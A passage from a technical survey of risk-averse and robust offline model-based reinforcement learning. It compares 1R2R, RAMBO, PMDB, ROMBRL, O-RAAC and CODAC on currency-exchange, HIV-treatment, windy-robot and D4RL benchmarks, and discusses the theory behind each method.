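| TD3+BC | 27.0 | 100.4 | 36 | 136 |
| CQL | 41.7 | 89.4 | 56 | 121 |
| MOPO | 55.0 | 64.7 | 74 | 87 |
| CODAC | 67.6 | 74.0 | 91 | 100 |
| Convert everything at once | 67.6 | 74.1 | 91 | 100 |

Compared with RAMBO, 1R2R gives up 28 units on average and gains 48 in the worst tenth of episodes. Risk-averse sampling accounts for nearly all of this, because 1R2R without it behaves almost exactly like RAMBO. For a trader who cannot afford a bad outcome, this is a good exchange, and none of the risk-neutral algorithms offers it. (MOPO comes closest in the tail, but its results varied greatly between seeds, with a standard deviation of 22 points.)

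CODAC's two scores match those of the simplest possible policy, converting everything immediately, so CODAC very probably learned that policy. Rigter and colleagues describe immediate conversion as one of two cautious strategies, the other being to convert gradually. Immediate conversion does better than 1R2R on the task's stated objective. 1R2R learned to be cautious, but not cautious enough by this measure, and in exchange it earned a slightly higher average. The tuning had picked α = 0.5, the strictest option available, so a smaller α might have brought 1R2R closer to immediate conversion.

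O-RAAC and IQL, another model-free algorithm, scored 0 on average and in the tail, meaning they ended up with no currency B. Both keep the policy near the recorded behaviour, which in this dataset is mostly to do nothing.

Lin and colleagues later tested PSPO on a similar liquidation task, where it earned more than O-RAAC, IQL, MOPO and COMBO (a model-based algorithm that lowers value estimates for generated data). Most of these algorithms had already done badly in the original tests. The comparison also measured total returns, not the worst tenth, so we can't use it to check 1R2R's advantage in the tail.

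### HIV treatment

In the HIV task, the state consists of the concentrations of six kinds of cells and viruses in a patient's blood, and the action sets the doses of two drugs. Each step lasts 20 days, and an episode lasts 50 steps. The reward is higher when there is little virus, and lower when the doses are large, to account for side effects. The efficacy of each drug varies randomly at each step, with a standard deviation of 15% of its usual value. The dataset contains all the experience a soft actor-critic agent collected until it reached about 40% of expert performance.

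1R2R scored 53.9 in the worst tenth and 73.5 on average. RAMBO, which has no aversion to noise, did about equally well, with 52.5 and 73.3. TD3+BC averaged 70.5, close to the other two, but scored only 35.8 in the worst tenth, which is why the tail needs to be measured separately.

CODAC scored 26.7 in the tail and O-RAAC scored 0.5. Rigter and colleagues suggest that it is hard to learn a whole distribution of returns from a fixed, very noisy dataset. If so, 1R2R has an advantage because it needs only an ordinary critic, which estimates the average return under the reweighted next states.

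### Robots in the wind

For the last group of tasks, Rigter and colleagues pushed the hopper and walker2d with a random horizontal force. Both robots can fall, which ends the episode early. The force changes at each step by a random amount of up to 10% of its maximum. At moderate noise, the maximum is 2.5 newtons for the hopper and 7 newtons for walker2d. At high noise, it is 5 newtons for the hopper and 12 newtons for walker2d. Each robot has new medium, medium-replay and medium-expert datasets at each noise level, 12 in all.

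| | 1R2R, CVaR | CODAC | RAMBO | CQL | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst tenth: medium | 31.2 | 32.4 | 25.5 | 36.8 | 35.5 |
| Worst tenth: medium-replay | 42.9 | 34.4 | 36.2 | 31.5 | 29.6 |
| Worst tenth: medium-expert | 36.6 | 36.5 | 25.6 | 58.9 | 58.5 |
| Worst tenth: all 12 | 36.9 | 34.4 | 29.1 | 42.4 | 41.2 |
| Average return: all 12 | 71.4 | 67.7 | 59.1 | 77.2 | 70.3 |

Rigter and colleagues conclude that 1R2R does best on the medium and medium-replay data. The averages clearly support this for medium-replay, but not for medium. On medium, 1R2R averages less than three of the other four algorithms in the table because of a poor result on walker2d at high noise (19.4, against 48.2 for TD3+BC). They also write that 1R2R considerably outperforms the earlier risk-sensitive algorithms. This is true of O-RAAC, which averages 10.3. 1R2R also has a higher tail score than CODAC on 9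 of the 12 datasets, but its average lead is only 2.5 points.

1R2R's weakest results are on medium-expert data. On walker2d at high noise, it scored 10.8 in the worst tenth, against 60.2 for TD3+BC and 55.5 for CQL. It also did much worse on average, at 49.9 against 107.0 and 104.3, so an overly cautious trade of average return for safety cannot explain the results. RAMBO, the other model-based algorithm, scored only 1.9 in the worst tenth.

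Rigter and colleagues cite earlier findings that model-based methods do poorly when the data mix distinct kinds of behaviour, as medium-expert data do. Such data also suit imitation, because many of the recorded actions come from an expert. TD3+BC stays near recorded actions, so it can reproduce much of that expertise without predicting the effects of wind. It reached these scores without tuning. Someone whose data include many good decisions would therefore have little reason to prefer 1R2R.

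The wind also changed the ranking of the other algorithms. On the ordinary hopper-medium-replay data IQL scored 94.7, but on the moderate-noise version its average return was −0.5. Rigter and colleagues take this as a warning against relying on deterministic benchmarks. The warning is sensible, but they ran IQL on the windy tasks with its D4RL settings, so some of the drop may be due to a lack of tuning.

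The Wang version of 1R2R averaged 33.5 in the tail, compared with 36.9 for the CVaR version. This may be because the Wang version never excludes the best candidates, so the policy still trains on some overoptimistic predictions.

Papers add randomness to these robots in different ways. In *RAMAC* (2025), for example, the robots receive random penalties when they move too fast or lean too far, and some episodes end early. Scores from such tests are not comparable with scores from tests that use wind.

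### Removing parts of the algorithm

Rigter and colleagues ran 1R2R without its risk-averse sampling, so that it stored next states as the ensemble predicted them. On three of the 12 D4RL datasets (hopper-random, walker2d-random and walker2d-medium-expert), the value estimates diverged in at least one of the five runs. On hopper-medium-replay, the score fell from 92.9 to 55.3. But on six datasets the version without risk aversion scored higher, in some cases only slightly. The largest of these gains was on walker2d-medium, where it scored 85.3 against 63.9 for full 1R2R, though full 1R2R's score on that dataset varied a lot between seeds.

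"One Risk to Rule Them All" also tests a version of 1R2R that uses a single model instead of an ensemble. This version is still risk-averse, but only to the noise that the model predicts. Training diverged on hopper-random and walker2d-random, and the version scored lower than full 1R2R on nine of the other ten D4RL datasets.

The table below compares the versions on each kind of task. For the robot tasks, it includes only datasets on which no tested version diverged, so it understates the benefit of the parts that some versions lack.

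| Task | Score | Full 1R2R | No risk aversion | One model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, 9 datasets | Average | 76.0 | 72.8 | 64.9 |
| Currency | Average | 78.8 | 99.7 | 80.1 |
| Currency | Worst tenth | 64.0 | 31.4 | 61.3 |
| HIV | Average | 73.5 | 56.7 | 64.3 |
| HIV | Worst tenth | 53.9 | 41.2 | 47.3 |
| Robots in the wind, 9 datasets | Average | 75.1 | 55.9 | Not tested |
| Robots in the wind, 9 datasets | Worst tenth | 42.0 | 30.2 | Not tested |

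In the currency task, risk aversion lowers the average return and raises the return in the worst episodes, as expected when an agent avoids real randomness. A single model does about as well as the ensemble there, because the random policy that collected the data tried nearly everything. In the windy robot tasks, risk aversion raises both scores. This would be expected if it mainly stops the policy from exploiting model errors, since a policy that relies on wrong predictions falls over and loses reward in ordinary episodes too. Risk aversion also raises both scores in the HIV task, mostly because some runs without it became unstable.

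Risk aversion has an uneven effect on the noiseless robots, and the ensemble appears to matter more. This may be because an ensemble helps even without risk aversion, since a policy cannot rely on any one network's mistakes when successive predictions come from different networks. Rigter and colleagues did not include a version with neither risk aversion nor an ensemble, which would have helped to separate the two effects.

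The settings chosen for D4RL are consistent with this. On nine of the 12 datasets, the best α was 0.9, the mildest option. The tuning excluded α = 1, which means no risk aversion, although it would have been selected on several datasets. Hopper-medium-replay, where risk aversion helped most, was the only D4RL dataset with a selected α of 0.5.

In a further test on the six windy walker2d datasets, 1R2R did far worse when it trained only on generated transitions than when half were real, as is usual. Rigter and colleagues write that their work "demonstrates that risk-aversion alone is sufficient to avoid distributional shift", but this result makes that claim hard to accept as it stands.

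| Average over six walker2d datasets | Worst tenth | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard 1R2R | 28.5 | 64.5 |
| No real data | 7.2 | 27.3 |
| 15 models instead of 5 | 23.6 | 60.1 |
| 50 candidate states instead of 10 | 26.3 | 61.7 |

On the high-noise medium-replay dataset, removing real data lowered the tail score from 46.0 to 1.8, while removing risk aversion lowered it only to 30.9. Real data therefore protected the policy more than risk aversion did on this dataset.

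Other parts of 1R2R also keep the policy near the data. Rollouts begin at recorded states and last at most five steps, and soft actor-critic normally uses the lower of two critics' estimates, which Luis and colleagues found could do as much as an explicit penalty. The experiments support the narrower claim that risk-averse sampling can replace a reward penalty or an explicit policy constraint in an algorithm that already has these safeguards. This is still useful because the same mechanism can handle real randomness. The test without real data is limited because the Gaussian models may be especially inaccurate for robots in the wind, and Rigter and colleagues did not repeat the test on the ordinary D4RL data.

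Enlarging the ensemble and sampling more candidates both gave similar or slightly worse scores on most of the six datasets, even though a larger ensemble should measure disagreement better and more candidates should approximate CVaR more closely. The worst result was on high-noise medium data, where the larger ensemble lowered the tail score from 19.4 to 4.1. One possible reason is that Rigter and colleagues had tuned α for the smaller version. The same α is slightly more cautious with 50 candidates, because ten candidates understate the true CVaR deduction. Another possible reason is that extra networks of the same kind, trained on the same data, share the errors that matter most.

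### Training on dynamic risk, scoring static risk

1R2R optimises a dynamic risk measure, but Rigter and colleagues evaluated it on static CVaR in the noisy tasks because it is unclear how to evaluate performance for dynamic risk. An evaluator can estimate static CVaR by running 200 episodes and averaging the 20 lowest returns. Dynamic CVaR cannot be calculated from total returns because it depends on the spread of possible values after each step.

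Because of this mismatch, a good dynamic policy may not score well. In the currency task, suppose two agents reach the same moment with 50 units of A left and a rate of 0.9. One has already received 75 units of B and the other 40, so if they convert now, they end with 120 and 85. If the worst tenth of episodes are those that end below 95, the first agent can stay out of that tenth by converting immediately. The second cannot, and might do better to wait for the rate to rise. A policy that is optimal for static CVaR can treat the two agents differently, but a 1R2R policy can't distinguish them because its three inputs don't include the amount of B already received.

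There is no fixed conversion between the α used in training and the level of static CVaR being targeted. The target was static CVaR at 0.1 on all 12 windy datasets, but the best training α was 0.9 on six of them, 0.7 on four and 0.5 on two. Nor did noisier datasets consistently need a lower, more cautious α. As noise increased, the best α fell from 0.7 to 0.5 on hopper medium-replay data but rose from 0.5 to 0.7 on walker2d medium-expert data. Without tests in the real environment, a user who wants to improve returns in the worst tenth of episodes would not know which α to choose.

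The wind force changes slowly, so a strong gust can last for dozens of steps and spoil a whole episode. Unless the robot can sense the force, the learned models represent it as independent noise at each step, which partly cancels over time, so they understate the risk of a bad episode. As with lasting model errors, applying CVaR at every step makes up for some of this understatement, but there is no reason to expect it to correct by the right amount.

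*Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* trains directly on static risk. It adds to the state the reward received so far and the discount on later rewards, so the policy can distinguish the two agents in the example. In an offline trading task whose price follows the same kind of process as the exchange rate, its CVaR version matched CODAC on the worst fifth of episodes, though their average returns differed. In a separate comparison that changed only the risk measure, applying the measure at every step made the policy more conservative and lowered its average return. This is indirect evidence about 1R2R, because 1R2R was not among the baselines and reweights next states instead of the estimated distribution of returns.

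Optimising static risk also has difficulties. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) examines a popular method that optimises static CVaR step by step while tracking the current risk level. It constructs a decision process in which no single policy of this kind is optimal for every starting risk level. A user who wants to protect the worst 5% of episodes instead of the worst 10% may therefore need a different policy, even if the first one already adapts to how the episode has gone so far.

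## Training against an adversarial model (RAMBO)

1R2R changes only the probabilities of outcomes that its networks predict, whereas a robust method can change the predictions themselves. *RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) proposed robust adversarial model-based offline reinforcement learning (RAMBO), which trains the dynamics model to fit the dataset while making the current policy perform as badly as possible. RAMBO needs no uncertainty estimate, because the model can become pessimistic wherever the dataset does not constrain its predictions.

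### The max-min problem

RAMBO seeks the policy π that achieves

the maximum over π of the minimum over T̂ in M of V(π, T̂),

where V(π, T̂) is the expected return of π in the model T̂. The set M contains every model that satisfies

(average over the dataset of the squared distance between T̂ and T̂_ML) ≤ ξ.

Here T̂_ML is the model that fits the data best by maximum likelihood, the distance is total variation, and ξ limits how far a model may depart from T̂_ML. The constraint averages only over recorded states and actions, so it does not limit predictions anywhere else. It is also loose for individual recorded transitions. With ξ = 0.0001, a model could be completely wrong about one in 10,000 of them.

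Uehara and Sun had already proposed this problem in a theoretical paper, which is the source of RAMBO's guarantee. If M contains the true environment, any policy's lowest return over M is a lower bound on its true return. The solution's return also falls short of any other policy's by at most an amount proportional to √C/(1 − γ)², where C compares the models' errors on the states and actions that the other policy visits with their errors on the data. C is at most the concentrability coefficient, so the data need to cover only one good policy.

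The guarantee assumes that the model class includes the true environment, that ξ is large enough for M to contain it, and that the learner solves the max-min problem exactly. Like the earlier bounds, the guarantee is too loose to predict the hopper's actual return.

### How the model becomes pessimistic

RAMBO approximates the solution by alternating between the two sides.

1. Train an ensemble by maximum likelihood, as for 1R2R. For the locomotion tasks, start the policy by imitating recorded actions.
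2. Generate rollouts of two or five steps with the current policy and the current model.
3. Update the actor and critic 1,000 times on real and generated transitions, to raise the policy's value.
4. Update the model 1,000 times to lower that value while still fitting the data, then return to step 2.

Step 4 minimises the loss

λ · V(π, T̂) − (average over the dataset of log T̂(s′,r|s,a)),

where λ sets the weight of the adversarial term, usually 0.0003. The gradient of V with respect to the model's parameters is

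expected value of [r + γ · V(s′) − Q(s,a)] · ∇ log T̂(s′,r|s,a),

with states, actions and outcomes that come from running the policy in the model. This is the usual policy-gradient formula with the model in the role of the policy. The bracket compares one predicted outcome with the average for that state and action, so a step down the gradient makes better outcomes less likely and worse ones more likely. The critic from step 3 supplies both V and Q.

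When the prediction is Gaussian and value is linear in the outcome with slope K, the expected gradient is K with respect to the predicted mean and zero with respect to the standard deviation. The adversarial term therefore shifts the prediction towards outcomes with lower value without widening it.

A rough calculation, not in the paper, gives the size of the shift. Suppose the network could adjust each prediction separately, and let an action make up a share p of the recorded transitions and a share q of the generated ones. The two terms of the loss balance when the mean has moved by λ · K · σ² · q/p. With K = σ = 1, the shift is 0.0003 if the action is equally common in both sets, 3 if it is 10,000 times rarer in the recorded data, and unbounded if it never occurs in the recorded data. In a real network, nearby predictions share parameters, so data on one action also limit the shift for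 similar actions.

Rigter and colleagues illustrate RAMBO with a one-dimensional task in which the reward equals the state and the data contain only actions between −0.3 and 0.3. The maximum-likelihood model predicted the best results for an action near 1, so a policy trained on that model without RAMBO chose that action. After 15 rounds of RAMBO with λ = 0.03, the model still fitted the data but predicted low states for actions outside the data's range. The policy then chose about 0.3, the best action in the data.

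The algorithm departs from the theory by replacing total variation with the likelihood term and by fixing λ in advance instead of adjusting it to enforce the limit ξ. The final model may therefore lie outside M, or may not be the worst model in it.

### When the adversary helps and when it hurts

RAMBO averaged 68.9 on D4RL's 12 locomotion datasets, the highest score in its original comparison and more than four points ahead of MOReL and COMBO. Rigter and colleagues chose among three settings for each dataset by testing policies in the simulator. One setting, λ = 0, turns the adversary off, and it performed best on four datasets. With the adversary off on all 12, the average was 57.9, so the 11-point gain comes from the other eight.

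The next table compares scores with and without the adversary on six of the datasets, using five-step rollouts.

| Dataset | λ = 0.0003 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 92.8 | 47.5 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 93.5 | 36.7 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 77.6 | 75.5 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 93.7 | 92.9 |
| walker2d-medium | 76.8 | 86.9 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 62.1 | 85.0 |

The adversary made a large difference on the hopper and hardly any on the halfcheetah, and it lowered both walker2d scores. On walker2d-medium-replay it also destabilised the critic. Rigter and colleagues tracked the sum of the critic's average value and the variance of that average over the last 100 rounds. This statistic was 259 without the adversary and 4.3 million with it. On hopper-medium and walker2d-random, the value estimates diverged when the adversary was combined with two-step rollouts.

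Rigter and colleagues also observed that too large a λ can make training unstable and the critic's values extremely negative. This is probably because predictions outside the data have no lower bound. The model's predictions keep shifting towards states with lower critic values, the critic learns from those states, and bootstrapping carries the low values back to states that the data cover. Too small a λ has no effect, because the model changes too slowly.

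RAMBO did poorly on D4RL's maze tasks, where a four-legged robot earns a reward only when it reaches a goal. RAMBO's average score over six datasets was 11, while the model-free IQL averaged 63. Rigter and colleagues suggest that model-based policies may be too aggressive in these tasks and run into walls.

RAMBO may benefit from introducing pessimism gradually. In a one-step task with four separate clusters of recorded actions, RAMBO averaged a reward of 1.49 and COMBO 1.41 over 20 seeds, where the best cluster gives 1.5. COMBO lowers the values of actions between clusters from the start, and its policy sometimes got stuck at a worse cluster. RAMBO starts with an ordinary model, so its policy can move past those actions before adversarial training makes the model pessimistic about them.

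### RAMBO and 1R2R compared

The Gaussian example in the discussion of 1R2R shows where 1R2R and RAMBO differ. Each action below has a value of 12 at the mean prediction, and the 1R2R scores use CVaR at α = 0.5. The last column is derived from RAMBO's loss, assuming the adversary works as intended.

| Action | 1R2R | RAMBO |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful data, noisy results | 8.71 | About 12 |
| No data, networks disagree | 8.71 | Falls during training |
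| No data, networks agree | 11.19 | Falls during training |

In the last row, the networks may all share an error, which 1R2R cannot correct. RAMBO can shift the predictions until they include a fall, even though no network predicted one at first. But RAMBO does not take agreement between the networks into account, so even when they agree because they have generalised correctly, the adversary can shift their predictions towards worse outcomes and cause the policy to miss a good action.

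In the first row, the likelihood term keeps the model close to the data, including their noise. RAMBO then maximises the ordinary expected return under that noise, which explains its low score in the worst currency-exchange episodes.

### Choosing among whole models (PMDB)

An algorithm can also choose among whole models without altering any of them. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (Guo, Shao and Geng, 2022) does this with PMDB. The algorithm starts from a belief, a probability distribution over transition functions, which an ensemble can approximate. For each state and action, PMDB works as follows.

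1. Draw N transition functions from the belief.
2. Compute the expected value of the next state under each of them.
3. Rank the N expected values and continue with the transition function that gives the k-th lowest.

The corresponding Bellman equation is

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ · (expected value, over draws of N models, of the k-th lowest expected Q(s′,a′)).

Because step 2 averages over each model's noise before the ranking, PMDB, like RAMBO, is averse to disagreement between models and neutral towards noise that they all predict. However, like 1R2R, it does not protect against an error that all the models share.

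Guo and colleagues prove that this procedure is equivalent to ordinary learning under a reweighted belief. If F is the fraction of models that give a lower expected value than some model, that model's weight is proportional to

F^(k−1) · (1 − F)^(N−k),

which is largest at F = (k − 1)/(N − 1). With N = 10 and k = 2, the peak is at the 11th percentile. If the expected values are normally distributed across models, the average deduction is 1.00 standard deviations, about as much as CVaR at α = 0.38 would subtract. With k = 2 the weight also drops to zero at the very worst model. One badly fitted network therefore has little influence, but the rule is no longer a coherent risk measure, because it ignores how bad the worst case is.

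Guo and colleagues designed PMDB to avoid two faults they see in robust optimisation. The robust solution depends on a single worst model, and the user must fix the set of plausible models before knowing which policy it will be used to evaluate. PMDB keeps the whole belief over models, and which models count as bad depends on the policy. Guo and colleagues prove that values fall as N grows and rise as k grows, so both settings have a predictable effect on caution. Setting N = k = 1 gives ordinary learning from an ensemble. Letting N grow while k/N stays fixed concentrates all the weight at one quantile, which recovers a form of robust optimisation.

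Guo and colleagues report that PMDB scores clearly higher than earlier methods on 9 of 18 D4RL datasets and competitively on the others. They did not tune PMDB separately for each task, so the result is more relevant to offline use than RAMBO's.

### When robustness and risk aversion coincide

The dual form already showed that a coherent risk measure equals a worst-case expectation for a single decision. Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, extend the connection to decisions over many steps and to a wider class of measures. In their soft version of robust optimisation, the adversary may replace the nominal transition distribution P with any distribution P̂, but at a cost D(P̂, P) that counts in the policy's favour:

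V(s) = maximum over a of R(s,a) + γ · (minimum over P̂ of [expected V(s′) under P̂ + D(P̂, P)]).

The inner minimum is a convex risk measure of V(s′), which satisfies the conditions for coherence except positive homogeneity. Conversely, every convex risk measure has a matching penalty D. Zhang and colleagues prove that when D and the risk measure match, the soft robust and risk-sensitive problems have the same optimal policy and assign the same values to every policy that depends only on the current state.

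Their main example sets D to 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The matching risk measure is the entropic one,

−(1/β) · log(expected value of e^(−βV)).

Suppose the hopper falls with probability 0.1, and the value is 0 if it falls and 60 if it doesn't. With β = 0.05, the entropic value is 38.65, well below the mean of 54. The adversary gets the same value by raising the probability of a fall to 0.69. This lowers the expected value to 18.57, and the penalty for changing the probability adds 20.08.

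In a finite problem, the theorem also covers the objective that 1R2R optimises. CVaR corresponds to a penalty on the adversary that is zero as long as no outcome becomes more than 1/α times as likely, and infinite otherwise. 1R2R is therefore already a robust method, with the averaged ensemble as its nominal model. It limits the adversary's change at every state and action, whether or not the dataset covers them, whereas RAMBO limits only the average change over the dataset. The theorem requires a separate penalty at each state and action, so it does not express RAMBO's objective as a risk measure.

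The theorem also does not address missing data, because the penalty D measures departure from the nominal model and does not shrink where that model is based on few observations. Zhang and colleagues also give an offline algorithm for the entropic case, but its guarantee assumes that the data cover everything any policy could reach, even under perturbed dynamics. This is a stronger assumption than the single-policy coverage that pessimistic methods need. The error bound also contains the factor e^(β/(1−γ))/β. For γ = 0.99, this factor is about 270 at β = 0.01 and 220,000 at β = 0.1, so the guarantee is useful only for mild risk aversion.

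### Anticipating the model's response (ROMBRL)

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that RAMBO's alternating updates treat the model as fixed during each policy update, even though the worst-case model depends on the policy. Their algorithm, ROMBRL, treats the policy as a leader and the model as a follower, and adds a correction to the policy's gradient for how the model would change in response. ROMBRL also adjusts λ during training to keep the model's average divergence from the maximum-likelihood model on the data below a limit ε.

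The correction can matter only while the model is not the worst one within the limit. Once it is, a small change in the model no longer affects the return to first order unless it breaks the limit, so the correction is zero. In an ablation on walker2d-medium, the correction alone did only slightly better than alternating updates, while full ROMBRL did much better. Only full ROMBRL adjusted λ, so enforcing the limit may account for much of its gain.

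Chen and colleagues tested the policies in the ordinary simulator and again with random errors added to each state change. The errors had a standard deviation of 5% of the change, and the training data contained no such errors. The table gives average scores over the nine non-random D4RL locomotion datasets.

| Method | Ordinary simulator | Added noise |
|---|---|---|
| ROMBRL | 92.8 | 93.4 |
| MOBILE | 95.9 | 85.3 |
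| CQL | 80.4 | 77.5 |
| RAMBO | 82.7 | 66.0 |

ROMBRL works better than MOBILE's uncertainty penalty when the environment does not match the data, and slightly worse when it does. Like ROMBRL, RAMBO trains against a worst-case model, but it loses a fifth of its score under noise, so an adversarial objective evidently does not guarantee robustness to a change in the environment. Each ROMBRL update takes about 13% longer than RAMBO's and 77% longer than MOBILE's.

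A second test used a simulated tokamak, a device that confines hot plasma for nuclear fusion. Policies trained on 111,305 transitions had to keep three properties of the plasma close to targets. ROMBRL's average tracking error was 47, compared with 68 for CQL, 156 for MOBILE and 168 for RAMBO. None of the algorithms had settings tuned for these tasks, and the simulator was an ensemble of neural networks, so the ranking might differ on real plasma. Both tests measured average performance and left out 1R2R, so they do not show whether ROMBRL performs better in the worst episodes than risk-averse sampling does.

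Chen and colleagues prove a performance bound for ROMBRL like RAMBO's and derive how large ε must be for the set of models to include the true environment. But for Gaussian models, the derivation assumes that every recorded state and action recurs many times, which almost never happens in the hopper's continuous data. They also report that two lemmas in Uehara and Sun's analysis of a similar objective are incorrect, so RAMBO's guarantee needs a new proof if it depends on those lemmas.

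Chen and colleagues set ε = 10 for every task in the main comparisons. When they varied it on hopper-medium-replay, the best ε was larger when the test-time noise was stronger. To choose ε for protection against a changed environment, a user therefore needs some idea of how large the change will be, and the dataset does not contain that information.

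## Risk aversion combined with a separate data constraint (O-RAAC, CODAC and MR-IQN)

A learner can also be risk-averse without a dynamics model. In O-RAAC, CODAC and MR-IQN, the critic learns the whole distribution of returns from an action, and the actor maximises CVaR or another risk measure of that distribution. Each algorithm also uses a separate technique to keep the policy near the data. Rigter and colleagues designed 1R2R to replace such pairs of techniques with a single one.

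### Why a return distribution is not enough

The critic outputs Z(s,a;τ), its estimate of the return that a fraction τ of episodes fall below. It learns these quantiles from the distributional Bellman equation, in which Z(s,a) has the same distribution as r + γZ(s′,a′). At τ = 0.1, the loss weights targets below the estimate nine times as heavily as targets above it, so the estimate settles where 10% of the targets lie below it. The CVaR at level α is the average of the quantiles from 0 to α.

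These quantiles describe aleatoric uncertainty, including the policy's own randomness, but not the uncertainty from the critic's limited data. Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani (2021) point out in *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that an actor will therefore exploit errors in a learned distribution just as it exploits errors in an ordinary value estimate.

Suppose the data contain hundreds of examples of hopper action A and none of action B. The critic correctly predicts returns between 40 and 80 for A. For B it extrapolates and predicts returns between 88 and 92, although B makes the hopper fall, for a return of 20. Lowering α does not help, because the worst return predicted for B is still higher than the best predicted for A. 1R2R can avoid this mistake if its networks disagree about B, but a method with a single return distribution has no such disagreement to measure.

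### O-RAAC: small changes to imitated actions

Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause (2021), in *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proposed O-RAAC, the offline risk-averse actor-critic. It builds each action from two parts:

a = b + λ · ξ(s,b),

where b comes from a model that imitates the recorded actions, ξ is a learned adjustment, and λ scales the adjustment. The objective is to choose ξ so that the return has the highest CVaR.

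1. Draw a batch of recorded transitions and move the critic's quantiles towards r + γZ(s′,a′), with a′ from the current policy.
2. Train the imitation model to reproduce the recorded actions. It is a variational autoencoder, a network that can generate several different actions for the same state instead of one average action.
3. Average the critic's quantiles at random levels between 0 and α, and update ξ to raise this average.

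The critic's target contains no risk measure, so caution does not compound from step to step as it does in 1R2R. But the actor's objective covers only the return from the current state onwards, so it doesn't quite optimise static CVaR either. In the earlier example of the stumbling hopper, the actor would recover carefully, although the best plan under static CVaR was to recover boldly. To justify using policies that depend only on the current state, Armengol Urpí and colleagues cite a theorem about dynamic risk, but their stated objective is the risk of the total return.

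O-RAAC was tested on D4RL data with random penalties added to the rewards. The halfcheetah, for instance, had a 10% chance of losing 70 points at each step where it exceeded a speed limit. The table gives raw returns in the worst tenth of episodes. The version of O-RAAC without risk aversion maximises the mean return and keeps the imitation model.

| Data | O-RAAC | No imitation | No risk aversion | Imitation only |
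|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | 214 | −55 | 66 | 10 |
| halfcheetah-expert | 595 | 3 | 556 | 260 |
| walker2d-medium | 751 | 55 | 31 | −84 |
| walker2d-expert | 1,172 | 54 | 773 | 345 |
| hopper-medium | 1,416 | 71 | 1,008 | 727 |
| hopper-expert | 980 | 474 | 606 | 774 |

Without imitation, the average returns were also very poor, so the algorithm was not trading average performance for safety. The same algorithm worked without imitation in an online task, where it could collect its own data. In this task, a car had to reach a goal quickly and had a 20% chance of a penalty at each step above a speed limit. The risk-averse learner stayed below the limit and scored 48 both on average and in the worst tenth of episodes, while a risk-neutral learner averaged 80 but scored only 16 in the worst tenth. A third learner, which assumed normally distributed returns, underestimated the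 risk and also drove too fast.

Risk aversion raised the average return on five of the six robot datasets. Armengol Urpí and colleagues attribute this partly to longer episodes and partly to robustness against distributional shift. The task design may also have helped. The hopper and walker2d lost points for leaning too far, and the episode ended if they leaned further, so avoiding the penalties also prevented falls.

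### CODAC: lower quantiles for unsupported actions

The imitation model hurts performance when much of the recorded behaviour is bad. Ma and colleagues' CODAC (conservative offline distributional actor-critic) lowers the critic's estimates instead of constraining the actor. It extends CQL's penalty on unsupported actions from the expected value to every quantile of the return.

In the version that Ma and colleagues analyse, each update lowers all the quantiles for an action by an amount that depends on

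(μ(a|s) − β(a|s)) / β(a|s),

where μ(a|s) is the probability that the actor chooses the action and β(a|s) is its frequency in the data. If the actor chooses an action half the time and the data contain it 1% of the time, the ratio is 49. If both frequencies are one half, the ratio is zero. Because each update shifts every quantile equally, it lowers the mean and the CVaR by the same amount, whatever the value of α.

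Ma and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a large enough penalty makes every estimated quantile a lower bound on the true one. The penalty must lower the estimates by an amount at least proportional to 1/(ζ√n), where n is the number of times the state and action occur in the data and ζ is the lowest probability density of the return anywhere in its range. When disasters are rare, few returns fall in the bad tail, so ζ is small and the penalty must be larger. In a deterministic task such as the standard hopper, a fixed policy has only one possible return, so no such ζ exists and the theorem does not apply.

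The practical algorithm works as follows.

1. Compute the usual quantile error on recorded transitions.
2. For random levels τ, add a penalty equal to a weight times the difference between a soft maximum of Z(s,a;τ) over all actions and Z at the recorded action. This pushes down the quantiles of highly rated actions and holds up those of recorded ones.
3. Update the critic to reduce the total, then update the actor to raise either the mean or the CVaR.

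The main test was a navigation task in which an agent could take a short route through a region with a small chance of a large penalty. The data came from training a risk-neutral agent that often took this route. One version of the task used a simple moving point, and the other used a four-legged robot called Ant. Each algorithm ran for 100 test episodes.

| | Point: worst tenth | Point: average | Point: steps at risk | Ant: worst tenth | Ant: average | Ant: steps at risk |
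|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODAC, CVaR at 0.1 | −14.7 | −6.1 | 0 | −687 | −456 | 348 |
| CODAC, mean | −52.0 | −8.6 | 108 | −847 | −433 | 936 |
| O-RAAC | −64.1 | −10.7 | 139 | −1,247 | −788 | 1,196 |
| CQL | −43.4 | −7.5 | 93 | −1,887 | −968 | 1,854 |

In the point task, CODAC with the CVaR objective avoided the risky region completely, although Ma and colleagues say the data contained no behaviour that did so. O-RAAC had the same objective but stayed close to a mixture of risky and untrained behaviour. CODAC with the mean objective took the short route through the risky region, so the penalty on unsupported actions was not enough by itself to make the agent avoid risks in the environment.

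The distributional critic also depended on the penalty. On D4RL medium-expert datasets, removing the penalty reduced the score from 94 to 12 on halfcheetah, from 112 to 26 on hopper and from 111 to 6 on walker2d.

Ma and colleagues also compared the critics' predictions with real returns. On walker2d replay data, O-RAAC's critic predicted about 770,000 when the true return was 118, so keeping the policy near the data did not keep the value estimates accurate. CODAC's critic predicted 98 when the true return was 127. On walker2d medium-expert data, however, it predicted 40 when the true return was 370, so CODAC's lower bound can be very loose.

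Optimising CVaR did not always improve the worst returns. On walker2d-medium with random penalties, CODAC's return in the worst tenth of episodes was 902 with the CVaR objective and 1,159 with the mean objective. Ma and colleagues suggest that CVaR estimates are noisier and can make training unstable.

### MR-IQN: the worst distribution near the critics' estimates

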